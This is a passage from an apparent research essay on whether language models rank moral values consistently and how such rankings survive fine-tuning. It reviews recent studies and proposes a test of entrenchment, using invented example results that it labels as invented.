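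Elo ratings are numbers, so they always produce a transitive ranking, even from cyclic choices such as A over B, B over C and C over A. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports such cycles among broad human values in nearly all the models tested.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity directly. The researchers took seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being, and asked five models which of two violations was worse. Each model judged all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more probable answer on every pair. Coin flips would produce such a match in about 0.24% of sets (7!/2²¹), so the choices were far from random. But the model followed its ranking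 with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

Swapping which violation came first also changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical care fell from first place to sixth. Averaging hid this instability. Four of the five models had a consistent ranking on average, with physical care first and loyalty last, but for three of them that ranking matched none of those from the individual sets. Human raters judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at every level, so the averages may partly reflect severity. All five models answered without reasoning first.

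A model might instead draw on several consistent rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted such choices better than one noisy ranking. But the same method also found several rankings of American cities by population in some models, so a mixture may not reflect several sets of values. Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit and found that a mixture could account for only 13 of their 60 sets.

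Rankings also depend on how the question is asked. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. Personal and practical values generally gained priority in the conflicts. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) looked for priorities in the activations of five models. Its predictions of conflicts between pairs of values it had not fitted were only partly successful.

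Even a perfectly stable ranking of this kind might not be an entrenchment ordering, because entrenchment concerns which rule an agent would give up, and the agent's choices show only which rule wins while it holds both. A person who always breaks a promise when doing so would prevent cruelty may still be equally reluctant to give up either rule.

### Orderings under weight updates

Resistance to change and the ordering of judgments coincide in a small model that Kai Yi Ji (2026) built for *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* The model chooses between workshops by adding the number of people who would benefit to a weight for any commitment. It learned a weight of about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge, so a pledge outweighs a promise in a choice, and removing its influence takes a larger change. Lowering the weights to 2.5 and 4.5 made the model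 break ordinary promises when at least three more people would benefit, and usually break pledges when at least five more would. When the difference was smaller, it kept its commitments as often as before. But the design gave each type of commitment a single adjustable number, which ordinary language models lack.

In ordinary models, firmness against prompts can differ from firmness against training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They started with supervised training, then added two further stages that could preserve or change the model's leaning. They then pushed the finished models towards the other party's answers and recorded the flip rate, the share of answers that switched. The table covers models that ended up leaning Democratic.

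| Leaning after the first stage | Flip rate under a prompt to switch | Flip rate after training on opposing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Neutral | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Republican | 0.06 | 0.83 |

Models that had started out Republican were the hardest to shift from their new answers with a prompt and the easiest to shift with training. Models with similar answers can therefore differ in what they would give up, as Abe and Bob did. Resistance also depended on the type of training. A second round of supervised training on a balanced mixture roughly removed any leaning, while a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to remove a strong one.

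*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on values from the start of pretraining. After further training on 60,000 samples of chemistry text, their scores on tests of values fell but stayed above those of the other models. Their refusals held up no better, and the success rate of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across all the models. Replaying 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

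*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) is closer to the running example, because the value it studied was compassion for animals. Later training in helpfulness weakened that value, while training in programming preserved it. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), an average of 84% of the gains from safety training survived later helpfulness training across four models. Whether a value survives therefore depends on the value, the model and the later data. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model's performance just after learning something does not predict how well the model will retain it.

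These experiments change the weights, as a test of entrenchment should, but they test how one value or opinion responds to outside pressure. None makes two moral judgments incompatible and records which one the model gives up.

### How to measure an ordering

Researchers could run that test with existing tools, as follows.

1. Choose moral judgments that the model already holds.
2. For each pair, write training data implying that the two can't both be right, without favouring either. Balance the number, length and order of mentions, and check that the first training steps push equally hard against both.
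3. Train a fresh copy of the model on each pair, stopping often to test both judgments in wordings that the training data did not include. Record which one the model drops first, or whether it drops both together or neither.
4. Repeat each pair about 20 times with different examples and random seeds. Two equally entrenched judgments would split 15 to 5 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time.

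Seven judgments form 21 pairs, so this would take 420 short training runs. The researchers could then check whether the results meet the conditions on entrenchment, starting with transitivity.

Testing dominance requires a pair of judgments in which one entails the other, such as the rule that cruelty is wrong and the verdict that burning cats is wrong. If the network usually gives up the verdict but keeps the rule, it violates dominance.

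To test the effect of rewording, the researchers would repeat the runs with "setting fire to a cat" in place of "burning a cat". The judgment should keep its place relative to all the others. They should analyse each wording separately before averaging, because Wasson and colleagues found rankings in their averages that were absent from the separate sets. They should also repeat the test with another training method, because the choice of method made a large difference to Liu and colleagues' results.

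### Three judgments in a cycle

Suppose the researchers test the cruelty rule, the promise rule and a rule against lying for gain, and obtain these invented results.

| Conflict | Judgment that usually yields | Runs in which it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty and promises | Cruelty rule | 16 of 20 |
| Promises and honesty | Promise rule | 17 of 20 |
| Honesty and cruelty | Honesty rule | 15 of 20 |

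Suppose also that every judgment withstands at least 200 training steps in every run. All three then resist change, but no entrenchment ordering fits the results. In the first two rows, cruelty is less entrenched than promises, and promises are less entrenched than honesty. An entrenchment ordering is transitive, so cruelty would have to be less entrenched than honesty, but the last row shows the opposite.

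Counting survivals alone would hide the cycle. Honesty survives 22 of its 40 runs, while cruelty and promises survive 19 each, so honesty would appear to rank first.

A mixture of orderings doesn't explain the results well either. Any single ordering can agree with at most two of the three rows, so however the model mixes orderings, the three expected proportions can't add up to more than 2. The observed proportions add up to 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.75 = 2.40, and chance would rarely produce an excess that large with 20 runs per pair. More likely, each judgment's resistance depends on what it conflicts with. For example, the promise rule might be firm in stories about animals and weak in stories about business because the two kinds of story engage different parameters.

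If the pattern persisted from one update to the next, the order of the updates would decide which judgment the model kept. The model would keep only the honesty rule if a developer first made the cruelty and promise rules conflict, and then made the surviving promise rule conflict with the honesty rule. Starting with promises and honesty would leave only the cruelty rule, and starting with honesty and cruelty would leave only the promise rule. With a fixed entrenchment ordering, the same judgment would survive all three sequences.
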